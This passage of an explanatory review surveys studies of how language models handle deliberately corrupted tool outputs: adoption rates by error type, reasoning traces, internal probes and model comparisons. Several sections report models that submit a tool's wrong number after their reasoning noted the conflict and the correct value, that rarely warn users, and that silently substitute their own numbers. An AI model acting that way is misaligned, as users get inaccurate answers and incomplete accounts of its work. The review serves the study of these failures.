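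The sign of a power is easy to check, but its size is hard to estimate. Rounding 7.3 to the power of 5.2 down to 7 to the power of 5 gives 16,807, while the true value is about 30,850, so the estimate is too rough to reveal a 10% error. A model that relied on quick checks would therefore reject the negative results for powers and accept the positive ones, which make up about half of the results.

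Seven of the 14 models copied between 48% and 50% of the wrong powers, as this account predicts. The published figures allow a closer check for Gemma-4-31B. It copied 72 of 150 wrong powers and no result with a reversed sign. Between 72 and 78 of the wrong powers it received had the correct sign, so it accepted at least 92% of those.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash does not fit this account. It copied 117 of the 150 results for powers, although at most 78 of the 150 had the right sign. It therefore copied at least 39 negative results, more than half of those it received, even though none of these powers could be negative.

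Ease of checking doesn't fully explain which wrong results get through, and logarithms are the strongest evidence of this. For example, the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 is 7.047. Repeated multiplication shows that 2.5⁷ is about 610 and 2.5⁸ about 1,526, so the answer must be slightly above 7, which rules out both typical P1 errors, 6.406 and 7.751. But models copied wrong logarithms more often than any other kind of wrong result. GPT-OSS-120B copied them in all 150 runs. In about half of those runs, the wrong result was negative when the true answer was positive.

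The order therefore seems to depend more on how much work the exact answer takes than on whether a quick check exists. Models can write out a sum in one line, whereas a logarithm to three decimals takes many steps. This is an inference from averages, though, and the order varies by model. The two Gemma models copied wrong quotients more often than wrong products, while GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano did the opposite.

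### Errors of a factor of ten

About half of the P2 errors change the result by a factor of ten or more, so a rough estimate should expose them. But the fall in adoption from P1 to P2 varied greatly between models. The table lists the adoption rates in percent. "Think" marks the version of a Qwen model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

| Model | P1, sign reversed | P1, all | P2, all | Relative fall from P1 to P2 |
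|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 92 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 20.4 | 5.8 | 72 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.3 | 23.8 | 7.0 | 71 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.3 | 21.0 | 6.6 | 69 |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 2.2 | 19.2 | 9.8 | 49 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.3 | 37.9 | 20.4 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.8 | 48.4 | 37.6 | 22 |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 13.8 | 39.4 | 30.9 | 22 |
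| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.4 | 48.8 | 40.1 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.2 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37.1 | 58.0 | 52.3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 43.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 | 9 |
| Muse Glimmer | 2.9 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2 |

Larger errors made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-OSS-120B, which still copied more than half of the P2 results. Muse Glimmer's rate also barely changed, but it copied so few results under P1 that the rate could not have fallen much.

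Models that rarely copied results with the wrong sign also tended not to copy results of the wrong size. The four Gemini and Gemma models almost never copied a reversed sign, and their adoption rates dropped by about 70% or more under P2. The four GPT models copied between a fifth and almost half of the sign-reversed results, and their rates fell by less than 20%. The Gemini and Gemma models therefore seem to compare the result with a rough expectation. The GPT models often fail to make this comparison or to act on it.

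Gemini-3.7-flash was careful but still copied 75 wrong results under P1, all with the right sign. Of these, 48 were powers, 24 were logarithms and three were products. Under P2 it copied only about six in 900 runs.

Yang and colleagues do not break the P2 results down further by error size, so the averages combine twofold errors with hundredfold ones. A model might reject the largest errors much more often than its overall P2 rate suggests.

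### Different digits or a different amount

The 2024 study measured the size of an error in two ways. Numeric difference is the absolute gap between the wrong number and the right one. String-edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one number into the other. For example, changing 123 to −123 takes one edit but creates a gap of 246, while changing 123 to 119 takes two edits and creates a gap of 4. Across the wrong results in the study, the two measures had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

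Sun and colleagues found that rejection rates closely followed string-edit distance but not numeric difference. They say this supports the view that language models memorise strings of characters rather than reason about arithmetic.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because absolute difference is a poor measure of how obvious an error is. An error of 180 turns 25 into 205, more than eight times the correct answer, but barely changes an answer in the hundreds of millions. Relative error would have been a fairer measure to compare with string-edit distance, but the study did not test it. Many of the larger edits probably also inserted or removed several digits, making the result visibly too long or too short. A person estimating the size of the answer would reject those results too.

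Experiments suggest that language models judge how similar two numbers are by both their digits and their size. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Distance on a logarithmic scale, which depends more on the ratio between two numbers than on the gap between them, accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings on average. String-edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one number into the other, accounted for 21% alone, and the two measures together accounted for 73%. The combined figure was 57% when the researchers used the plain difference instead of the logarithmic distance.

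Marjieh and colleagues also had models choose which of two chemical concentrations was closer to a target. With a target of 331 and a choice between 231 and 357, the correct answer is 357, but 231 differs from the target in only one digit. Models sometimes chose wrong in such cases because the digits were similar.

The effect of characters is stronger in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 of these models and found that how similar they rated two measurements depended strongly on how alike the text looked. Two widely used models rated 2.5 metres as closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Embedding models do not answer questions or use calculators, so this is only indirect evidence about chat models.

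The 2026 results are hard to explain by string-edit distance alone. Changing the logarithm 7.047 to 7.751 takes three edits, and adding a minus sign takes only one more, yet reversing the sign cut average adoption from 56.3% to 14.7%. In 2024, reversed signs were also the most obvious fault to GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5, even though each was a single edit. The stronger models, at least, seem to treat a minus sign differently from other characters.

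### Large answers

All five models in the 2024 study rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above one million. They also did worse on equations containing larger numbers, although large numbers do not always make an equation hard. Sun and colleagues point out, for example, that (1000 − 998) × 2 is easier than 10 × 11 × 12.

The drop above one million may have more to do with multiplication than with the length of the answer. The numbers in these equations go no higher than 1,000, so an equation with only one multiplication can never give more than two million and rarely gives more than one million. Nearly all the answers above one million must therefore be products of three large numbers. The study cannot separate the effect of a long answer from that of two difficult multiplications, and the 2026 data show that models often accept wrong products even from a single multiplication.

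### Problems the model can solve

A model should be more likely to notice a wrong answer to a problem it can easily solve itself. Sun and colleagues tested this by sorting the equations into three groups for each model: those it solved when asked directly, those it solved only with step-by-step reasoning or worked examples, and those it never solved. Models rejected wrong results more often on equations that were easier for them to solve.

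GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and Command-R+ rejected most of the wrong results even for equations they had failed under every prompt. This is possible because a wrong sign or size can reveal an error without a full solution. The two smaller models let more errors through. The easy equations probably also contained smaller numbers and fewer multiplications, so the trend may partly reflect those features rather than the model's ability.

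The 2026 data are only a limited test of the same idea, because the models could solve most of the problems. For five of the six operations, the pooled adoption rate is within one percentage point of the override rate.

The two rates differ more for exponentiation, where models copied 48.0% of all wrong powers and 43.8% of those they had solved correctly without the tool. The gap was much wider for some models. Gemma-4-31B copied 48.0% of all wrong powers but 30.0% of those it could solve, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash copied 78.0% and 56.7%. Qwen3-30B copied a larger share of the powers it could solve, 75.0% compared with 58.7% of all wrong powers.

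## Whether models notice the error, and what they do then

A model that copies a wrong result may not have noticed the error, or it may have doubted the result and copied it anyway. Adoption rates don't distinguish these cases, so researchers check separately whether the model states a doubt, gives a corrected answer or warns the user. Even when it does none of these things, there may be an internal signal, which is a pattern in the numbers the network computes that differs between right and wrong results. Researchers look for that too.

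Any of these events can occur without the others. In the run recorded by Adeniji and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the calculator's result for 2 × 3 without stating a doubt or warning the user. In hundreds of runs of the 2026 code-interpreter test, by contrast, the model's reasoning mentioned both a conflict and the right answer, but the model still submitted the wrong one.

### Judging a result on request

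The most direct test of explicit doubt is the accept-or-reject task that Sun and colleagues gave their five models in 2024. They showed each model an equation with a calculator result and asked it to give some reasoning, then answer "Accept" or "Reject". Half of the 600 results were wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions with and without a short warning that the tool can be wrong.

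| Model | Basic prompt | Basic prompt with warning | Step by step | Step by step with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79 | 86 | 70 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Command-R | 62 | 64 | 59 | 68 |
| Command-R+ | 83 | 89 | 73 | 78 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 92 | 94 | 95 | 96 |

GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 made the right decision over 90% of the time without any warning. Command-R did only slightly better than the 50% it would have reached by accepting every calculator output.

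These scores also imply a minimum number of wrong results that each model caught. GPT-3.5's 79% is about 474 right decisions. At most 300 of those were about correct results, so it must have rejected at least 174 of the 300 wrong ones, or 58%. Yet when asked to solve the equations with the same wrong results in the prompt, it gave the right answer only 22.7% of the time. So for at least a third of the equations, GPT-3.5 rejected the wrong result when asked to judge it but failed to correct it when asked for the answer.

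Models rejected wrong results more often than they corrected them, only partly because rejecting is easier. GPT-3.5 could solve up to 85.3% of the equations without a tool, and Sun and colleagues note that models often rejected a result they had failed to correct, even when they could have solved the equation on their own.

Models probably notice errors by themselves less often than this task suggests, because asking them whether to accept a result already hints that it might be wrong.

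Without a warning, GPT-3.5 and Command-R mostly erred by accepting wrong results. When the prompt included a hint that the tool could fail, they leaned heavily towards "Reject", turning down many correct results too. Sun and colleagues do not give the rates. Under the basic prompt, the warning still raised GPT-3.5's score from 79% to 86%, so the model gained more from catching wrong results than it lost by rejecting correct ones. With step-by-step reasoning, the same warning lowered its score from 70% to 67%. The larger models made both kinds of error about equally often.

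Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of three of the five models when there was no warning. Most errors under this prompt were false rejections, which happened because the model miscopied the equation while working through it. For example, a model might change 9 × (20 + 7) to 9 × (20 + 1), get 189 and reject the calculator's correct answer of 243.

In another version, the prompt gave a confidence score for each calculator result, which the researchers had computed by comparing the result with the true answer. The score largely revealed which results were wrong, although the models were not told how it was computed. Even with this hint, accuracy ranged from 67% to 96%.

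### Extra tool calls

When nobody asks a model to judge a result, its tool calls offer some indirect evidence of whether it noticed an error. Yang and colleagues divided the average number of calls with a corrupted tool by the average with a correct one. Nearly every model called the code interpreter more often when the results were wrong.

The tool differs between the two conditions only in the numbers it returns. A model whose behavior didn't depend on whether a number was plausible should make about as many calls in both, so the wrong numbers evidently changed what most models did next.

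Extra calls are still weak evidence of doubt. A model might run its code again because the output has too many decimals, without suspecting the value. The averages also pool all runs, so they do not show whether the models that made extra calls were the ones that later rejected the number.

### Doubts in the reasoning

For more direct evidence, Yang and colleagues examined what six models wrote just before a final answer that contained the wrong number. They used another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to check this reasoning for stated conflicts with a tool result and for any mention of the correct value. They gave this judge the problem and the earlier tool results, but not the final answer or the name of the model being judged.

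The table covers the P1 runs in which four of the models copied the wrong number. The last three columns are percentages of the runs with readable reasoning.

| Model | Runs with readable reasoning | Mentioned a conflict | Mentioned the correct value | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 355 of 355 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 173 of 173 | 96.0 | 64.2 | 6.9 |
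| GPT-5.4-nano | 499 of 544 | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 368 of 439 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

In its reasoning, Qwen3-30B-Think mentioned a conflict with a tool result in 312 of its 355 runs and the correct value in 259, so at least 216 runs (312 + 259 − 355) mentioned both. In those runs, the model still submitted the tool's number. None of its 355 final answers warned the user.

The much lower figures for the GPT models may reflect gaps in the available text. OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which can leave out a passing doubt, whereas the Qwen models provide their full reasoning. Google also releases only summaries, and even these were rare for the two Gemini models. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite had a readable summary in three of 214 copying runs and Gemini-3.7-flash in five of 75, too few for a meaningful percentage.

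The conflict figures for the Qwen models are probably too high as a measure of how often they noticed the planted error, because they include remarks about rounding and formatting, which are likely to be common in a task that asks for exactly three decimals. When three people labelled a sample of Qwen reasoning from the web-search test, the majority disagreed with about one in six of the conflicts the judge had found. But the judge read only the reasoning attached to the final answer, so it missed doubts the model had stated earlier and then dropped.

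Mentions of the correct value are better evidence, because the corrupted tool does not print that value and the model presumably worked it out in text in most cases. Some mentions could be accidental, since the answer to about half of the modulo problems is the first number in the question. But modulo problems make up only 64 of the 355 runs for Qwen3-30B-Think. Even if all 64 contained accidental mentions, the correct value would still appear in 195 of the other 291 runs (67%).

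#### How often models report a problem when nothing is wrong

Yang and colleagues do not report how often the same models mention a conflict when the tool is correct, so it is hard to say how much of the 87.9% comes from the corruption.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured such a baseline for six models on multi-step tasks such as managing files and booking travel. In four of the five conditions, his software caused one fault per trial. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others were silent, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with one item missing. The fifth condition had no fault.

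A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was given one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether there had been a fault. For trials without a planted fault, it judged a call from the middle of the run. By its judgments, agents treated the result as a problem after 91.3% of explicit errors and 58.8% of silent faults, but also in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded.

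If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of the silent-fault trials even without the fault, as in the baseline, then the fault accounts for 32 points of the 58.8%. That means it prompted a report in about 44% of the trials in which the agent would otherwise have stayed silent (32 out of 73.2). This estimate is rough because it assumes unfounded complaints are equally common in both conditions. The tasks also contained little arithmetic, so the rate for calculators could be quite different.

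Kraishan first tried to code a third category, for agents that noticed an anomaly and then explained it away, but human and automatic labels agreed too poorly to use it (kappa = 0.47). Agreement was higher, at 0.69, on the simpler question of whether the agent treated the result as a problem. This matters for the Qwen runs, because a model that mentions a conflict and then submits the tool's number may well have explained the conflict away.

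### Doubt does not ensure a correct answer

In Kraishan's trials with faults, agents recovered 55.6% of the time when they had reported a problem and 55.7% when they had not. Reporting may still help, because these overall figures combine different types of fault, and agents noticed silent faults least often but recovered from them relatively well. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent had reported a problem. This link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

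His measure of recovery also misses an important kind of failure, in which the agent only passes a wrong number on to the user. The measure counts an agent as recovered if the files, bookings and other records end up as they did in a fault-free run by the same model, and passing on a wrong number would not change those records.

A model can avoid the tool's wrong number and still fail to give the right answer, as arithmetic tests show by checking the answer itself. Gemma-4-31B often did this in the side experiment in which Yang and colleagues recorded both accuracy and adoption of the tool's wrong number for 100 problems. GPT-OSS-20B avoided the wrong number in 54 of its 100 runs. Of those 54, it answered correctly in 28, gave another wrong number in three and never completed an answer in 23. Some of its correct answers may not have involved rejecting a tool result, because it received no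 result in 23 of the 100 runs.

### Warnings to the user

Even if a model copied the wrong number, a warning in its final answer could prompt the user to check it. Across P1 and P2, Yang and colleagues could assess 7,520 final answers that contained the interpreter's wrong number, and only 119 of them (1.6%) warned the user.

Three models gave 107 of the 119 warnings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest rate, with 74 warnings in 774 answers (9.6%). Qwen3-235B-Think warned in 17 of 261 answers and Gemma-4-12B in 16 of 248, or about 6.5% each. The other 11 models gave 12 warnings in 6,237 answers. Six of them gave none, including GPT-5.4-nano, which repeated 1,036 wrong numbers.

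The prompt required the answer on a final line in a fixed format but allowed other text before it, so models could include a warning. It did not tell them to report problems, so the rate shows how often they did so unprompted.

Qwen3-235B-Think did not warn users more often when the errors were larger. Among answers that copied the calculator's wrong result, it included a warning in 12 of 173 under P1 and in five of 88 under P2. Its reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 166 of the 173 P1 runs, so it usually noted the conflict without telling the user.

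How often a model warns the user can depend very much on the tool. Muse Glimmer warned the user in 53.3% of the web-search runs in which it gave the planted answer, but in none of the 37 code-interpreter answers that Yang and colleagues could assess. A different language model judged the search warnings, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Most other models rarely warned the user with either tool.

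### Silent substitution

A model can also correct the error without telling the user. In this behavior, called silent substitution, the model replaces the tool's result with its own number, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with 2 × 3.

If a model replaces a wrong calculator result with the right answer and does not say so, the user does not learn that the calculator is faulty and may rely on it for a calculation the model cannot check. Replacing the result without saying so is worse if the calculator was right and the model wrong, because the user sees a wrong number that appears to come from a calculator.

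We can learn little from these studies about how often models replace a tool's wrong number with their own without saying so. Yang and colleagues count warnings only in runs where the model copied the wrong number, so their results don't show how often models that corrected the error also disclosed it. Sun and colleagues score only the final answer. Kraishan bases detection on what the agent wrote, so an agent that silently used its own number would be counted as missing the error. The Opus example is a single run, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is.

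There is better evidence that the harmful form, in which a model replaces a correct result with a wrong number of its own, is rare in simple arithmetic. When the code interpreter worked correctly, the six models that Yang and colleagues tested gave the right answer in 99.3% to 100% of runs, so they must rarely have done this. These were the same single-operation problems as in the main test, and longer tasks would give a model more chances to make such a mistake.

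### A signal inside the model

A language model represents text as lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a stack of layers before it produces the next piece of text. Researchers can record these activations and use them to train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to sort cases into two groups.

Yang and colleagues recorded the activations of three models just after the first tool result arrived, before the models responded to it. They then took runs in which the model used the tool's number and trained probes to distinguish those where the number was correct from those where it was wrong.

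On problems left out of their training, the probes reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.997 for Qwen3-30B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen run with a wrong result higher than a randomly chosen run with a correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The activations therefore separated correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly, even though the models used both. Yang and colleagues also used differences in activations to steer the models away from copying, with mixed success.

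These scores do not prove that the models knew the result was wrong, because a probe can pick up information that has no effect on what the model writes.

The information may also concern how the number looks rather than whether it is correct. If the model's code rounded a result to 7.047, multiplying it by 1.1 would give 7.7517, which has four decimals instead of three. If such extra digits reached the model, a probe could recognise a corrupted result without information about the true logarithm. Yang and colleagues report no control for this. The near-perfect scores make such a cue more plausible, because some P1 errors are only about 1%, and models usually need many written steps to compute a logarithm or power that precisely.

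The two groups of runs also contain different problems. For Gemma-4-31B, the group with correct results includes all 300 problems, 100 of which are addition or modulo problems. Under P1, the model copied no wrong results for those two operations. A probe could therefore improve its score just by recognising the type of problem, although that alone would not separate the groups perfectly.

For comparison, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) studied the errors a small model, Gemma 2 2B, made when adding three-digit numbers without a tool. The best probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90% accuracy on problems that the model got wrong about half the time. Most of the error detectors also predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the model's own first digit would be right, compared with 50% for guessing.

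A probe might find the correct sum by reading the two numbers in the question and learning to add them itself. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained probes on the fifth layer, an early one, and found that they could read the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. The correct sum became readable only in much later layers. Probes that did the addition themselves should have succeeded as soon as both numbers were readable. The researchers conclude that the model probably holds partial, noisy information about the correct sum, but they do not claim that it holds a clean copy.

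This makes it plausible that a model can have better information than its answer reflects, but the experiment tested the model's own mistakes, not wrong numbers from a tool. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B also worked at layer 7 of more than 20, whereas the correct sum in Gemma 2 2B was not readable that early. The two models and tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but such an early signal could easily come from how the corrupted number looks, without the model having worked out the right one.

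## Small, large and thinking models compared

In the code-interpreter test by Yang and colleagues, the larger model in a family usually copied the wrong number less often than the smaller one. When the errors were small, the thinking versions of the Qwen3 models also copied them less often than the non-thinking versions. But some developers differed from each other by more than either of these gaps. The highest P1 adoption rate of any Google model was 23.8%, less than half the lowest rate of any OpenAI model, 48.8%.

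Size seemed to matter more in 2024, when Sun and colleagues found that small models missed many calculator errors, while larger ones could recognise most of them.

### Five pairs of models

The 2026 test includes five pairs of models from the same family but of different sizes. The table gives their P1 rates in percent. A figure such as 235B means 235 billion parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training.

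| Larger and smaller model | Adoption, larger | Adoption, smaller | Override, larger | Override, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B | 37.9 | 52.2 | 34.0 | 52.2 |
| Gemini-3.7-flash and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 8.3 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano | 48.8 | 60.4 | 49.1 | 60.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-12B | 20.4 | 21.0 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0 | 54.6 | 59.2 | 55.5 |

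In the first three pairs, the larger model copied the calculator's wrong answer less often, by 12 to 16 percentage points. The gap is about as wide in the override rates, which cover only problems the model can solve, so worse arithmetic alone does not explain why the smaller models copied more. The Gemini pair is a weaker test of size than the other two because its models also differ in version, and better training may explain why the newer one copied less.

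The two Gemma models are practically tied, although one has more than twice as many parameters. In the GPT-OSS pair, the larger model copied the wrong result in 31 more runs out of 900. The difference may come from how often the models use the tool. If GPT-OSS-20B skipped the tool as often as it did in the separate runs with a correct tool, it copied about 66% of the wrong results it saw, more than the 58.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. However, Yang and colleagues do not report how often the larger model skipped the tool. On the GSM-Hard word problems, where they counted only runs with a tool call, the two GPT-OSS models were nearly equal.

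Under P2, the larger model again copied the calculator's wrong answers less often in every pair except GPT-OSS. Five pairs are too few to establish a general effect of size, but they show that a larger model can copy wrong answers just as often as a smaller one.

#### Where the larger models did better

The larger models' advantage depends on the kind of error. GPT-5.4-mini copied results with a reversed sign about half as often as GPT-5.4-nano, but the two models copied wrong results with the correct sign at almost the same rate. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's advantage under P1 therefore came from rejecting results with an impossible or implausible sign. Qwen3-235B, by contrast, also did much better than Qwen3-30B on wrong results with the correct sign, copying 66.4% of them compared with 88.2%.

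The operation matters too. Qwen3-235B copied 11.3% of wrong sums and Qwen3-30B 36.7%, but on logarithms they differed by only three points. In three of the five pairs, the larger model actually copied more wrong logarithms than the smaller one:

- GPT-5.4-mini copied 98.7% and GPT-5.4-nano 89.3%.
- GPT-OSS-120B copied 100% and GPT-OSS-20B 94.0%.
- Gemma-4-31B copied 42.0% and Gemma-4-12B 28.0%.

But Gemma-4-31B did better on multiplication, where it copied 8.0% of wrong products, compared with 20.7% for Gemma-4-12B. The two differences roughly cancel out, so the models' overall rates are tied.

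### Good solvers that trust the tool

Models that were good at arithmetic did not reliably copy fewer wrong results from the tool. Four of the 14 models solved between 93% and 94% of the problems without the tool, but their P1 adoption rates ranged from the lowest in the test to the highest.

| Model | Base accuracy (%) | Adoption rate, P1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 93.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 94.0 | 8.3 |
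| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6 | 60.4 |

GPT-5.4-nano and Muse Glimmer are less than one point apart in base accuracy, yet GPT-5.4-nano copied the wrong number about twelve times as often.

Across all 14 models, the correlation between base accuracy and P1 adoption, calculated from the published rates, is −0.18. Better solvers copied slightly less, but base accuracy accounts for only about 3% of the variation in adoption. Without the non-thinking versions of Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B, which have the two lowest base accuracies, the correlation is close to zero (0.02). Under P2, the correlation across all 14 models is 0.10, so better solvers copied very slightly more.

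With so few models, the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the P1 correlation runs from about −0.65 to 0.39, so a moderate correlation in either direction is possible. Most of the models also solve over 80% of the problems, so a test that included much weaker models might find a stronger correlation.

A model's developer is a better predictor of how often it copies wrong results than its base accuracy is. The four OpenAI models solved 90% of the problems on average and copied 55% of the wrong results, while the four Google models solved 85% and copied 18%. The study does not identify what in their training causes this difference.

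A model family that is cautious with the code interpreter is not always cautious with other tools. When the tool was a second language model that summarised documents, the Google models adopted an average of 41% of its false claims, compared with 37% for the OpenAI models. Muse Glimmer, the most cautious model with the interpreter, adopted 49.9% of the false claims in summaries and 67.7% of the planted answers in web search.

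### Thinking and non-thinking versions

Two of the Qwen models appear in the test both with and without thinking, which allows a closer comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Base accuracy | Adoption, P1 | Adoption, P2 | Override, P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 87.6 | 39.4 | 30.9 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8 | 37.9 | 20.4 | 34.0 |
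| Qwen3-235B-Think | 91.1 | 19.2 | 9.8 | 17.0 |

Under P1, thinking lowered adoption by 12.8 points for the 30B model and by 18.7 points for the 235B model. Under P2, it lowered adoption by 10.7 points for the 235B model but raised it by 4.1 points for the 30B model. The rise could be due to chance, since a difference at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if thinking had no effect (p = 0.08). The other three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.0001 for each).

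Even if the rise is due to chance, thinking didn't help Qwen3-30B when the errors were large and should have been easiest to spot. Similarly, with thinking, the smaller model copied wrong results that had the right sign 65.1% of the time, down from 88.2%, but its rate for results with the sign reversed fell only from 16.2% to 13.8%. The extra reasoning seems to have helped mainly with wrong results that looked plausible, perhaps because the model worked out more of the answers in full.

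Being able to work out a product is not enough to keep a model from copying a wrong one. Qwen3-30B without thinking copied 54.7% of the wrong products, and its override rate of 95.2% implies that it could solve at most 28 of the 50 by itself. The thinking version could apparently solve all or nearly all of them, yet it copied 55.3%. For addition, however, thinking reduced the smaller model's adoption rate from 36.7% to 8.0%.

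A thinking version may also differ from its counterpart in how the developer trained it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the written reasoning. Reasoning does not guarantee caution either. Yang and colleagues ran the GPT-5.4 and Gemini models with reasoning too, at medium effort. These models include GPT-5.4-nano, which copied the most under P1, and Gemini-3.7-flash, which copied the second least.

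#### Reasoning models that report fewer problems

Kraishan also compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same family, matching their runs by task and fault, and found less benefit. The three pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two versions of Qwen3.

After a fault, the reasoning models treated the tool result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts. The difference was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and smallest for DeepSeek, at 4.0 points, which could be due to chance. The reasoning models were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after the failed call. The two groups recovered about equally often, and the 2.4-point difference was well within chance.

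These results do not contradict the fall in adoption that Yang and colleagues measured. Kraishan's comparison combines silent faults with three kinds that produce an error message, so it is weak evidence about silent errors in particular, and weaker still about wrong arithmetic. A reasoning model might also resolve a doubt in its trace without mentioning it in its reply, which Kraishan would count as a missed problem. Still, his data give reason not to assume that thinking models are better at detecting tool faults in general.

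### A tool that stronger models obeyed more

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) reports that stronger models defer to a tool more, which seems to conflict with the results for the Qwen, Gemini and GPT-5.4 pairs. The tool was a graph neural network, a program that classifies items using both their content and their links to other items. In the main experiment, it assigned each research paper to one of 40 subjects, partly from the citations between papers. The researchers did not corrupt its output, so the mistakes came from the network itself.

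One study tested four small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest could hardly use the tool. The others gave the same answer as the tool for 60% of papers at 1.5 billion parameters, 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. The tool could also return a score meant to flag likely misclassifications, but in 83% of cases the largest model called the tool once, for the label, and never requested the score.

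This agreement made the largest model less accurate than it could have been. Wang and Vemuri compared it with an ideal selector that, for each paper, picks the best answer from three agents: one with the neural network, one that can look up the subjects of neighbouring papers, and one with neither tool. The selector was right 12 to 22 percentage points more often, depending on how closely a paper's subject matched those of its neighbours. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was 9 to 18 points.

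There are good reasons to doubt that the trend carries over to broken calculators. A model can check a product by redoing the multiplication, but it has no comparable way to check a paper's subject label. Without tools, the largest Qwen2.5 model classified only 16% to 42% of papers correctly, compared with 30% to 71% for the neural network, so following the tool was usually better. In the arithmetic test, the models could solve most of the problems alone, and the tool was always wrong.

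The 1.5-billion-parameter model also did not benefit from disagreeing with the tool more often. When it gave a different answer, it mostly did worse, and its accuracy was 12 to 28 points below the tool's. The rise in agreement from 60% to 97% may largely reflect a growing ability to use the tool properly.

No real agent could match the ideal selector, because it has to know the right answers. Wang and Vemuri tried to predict which agent to trust from information available at the time, such as the network's stated confidence. Their best methods recovered between a sixth and a third of the possible gain. Much of the deference they observed would therefore have been hard for the model to avoid.

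Their prompt also told the model to consult its tools, and all four models were smaller than any model in the 2026 arithmetic test that has its size in its name. On arithmetic, the trend reverses among larger Qwen models, with Qwen3-235B copying less than Qwen3-30B. The part of the finding most likely to apply to calculators is that a model has to use a tool competently before it can rely on that tool too much.

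### The largest models

Yang and colleagues tested four frontier models only on web search, using 90 of the study's 418 factual questions and running each question once per condition. The table shows the results in percent. The last column covers questions the model had answered correctly without search.

| Model | Correct without search | Copied the planted answer | Copied it despite a correct answer without search |
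|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

The samples are too small to rank the four models. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5 in the last column runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. All four models often replaced a correct answer with a planted one.

Within the GPT-5.4 family, larger models copied fewer of the planted answers. GPT-5.4 copied 52.0%, GPT-5.4-mini 72.0% and GPT-5.4-nano 83.4%, although only the two smaller models answered the full set of questions. But Gemini-3.7-flash, an inexpensive model, copied only 41.1% on the full set, a lower rate than any of the four larger models had on the questions they answered.

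These search results only loosely predict how models would treat a calculator. Across the 14 models that took both tests, P1 adoption in web search correlates with P1 adoption with the code interpreter at about 0.64, so models that trust one tool tend to trust the other. But five of the 14 copied between 41% and 63% of the planted search answers, close to the range of the frontier models, while their rates with the code interpreter ran from 8% to 48%.

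In the two smaller studies from October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each corrected a wrong tool result at least once. However, the faults in those studies could disappear when the tool was called again, which makes recovery easier.

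## Why a model copies a number it could correct

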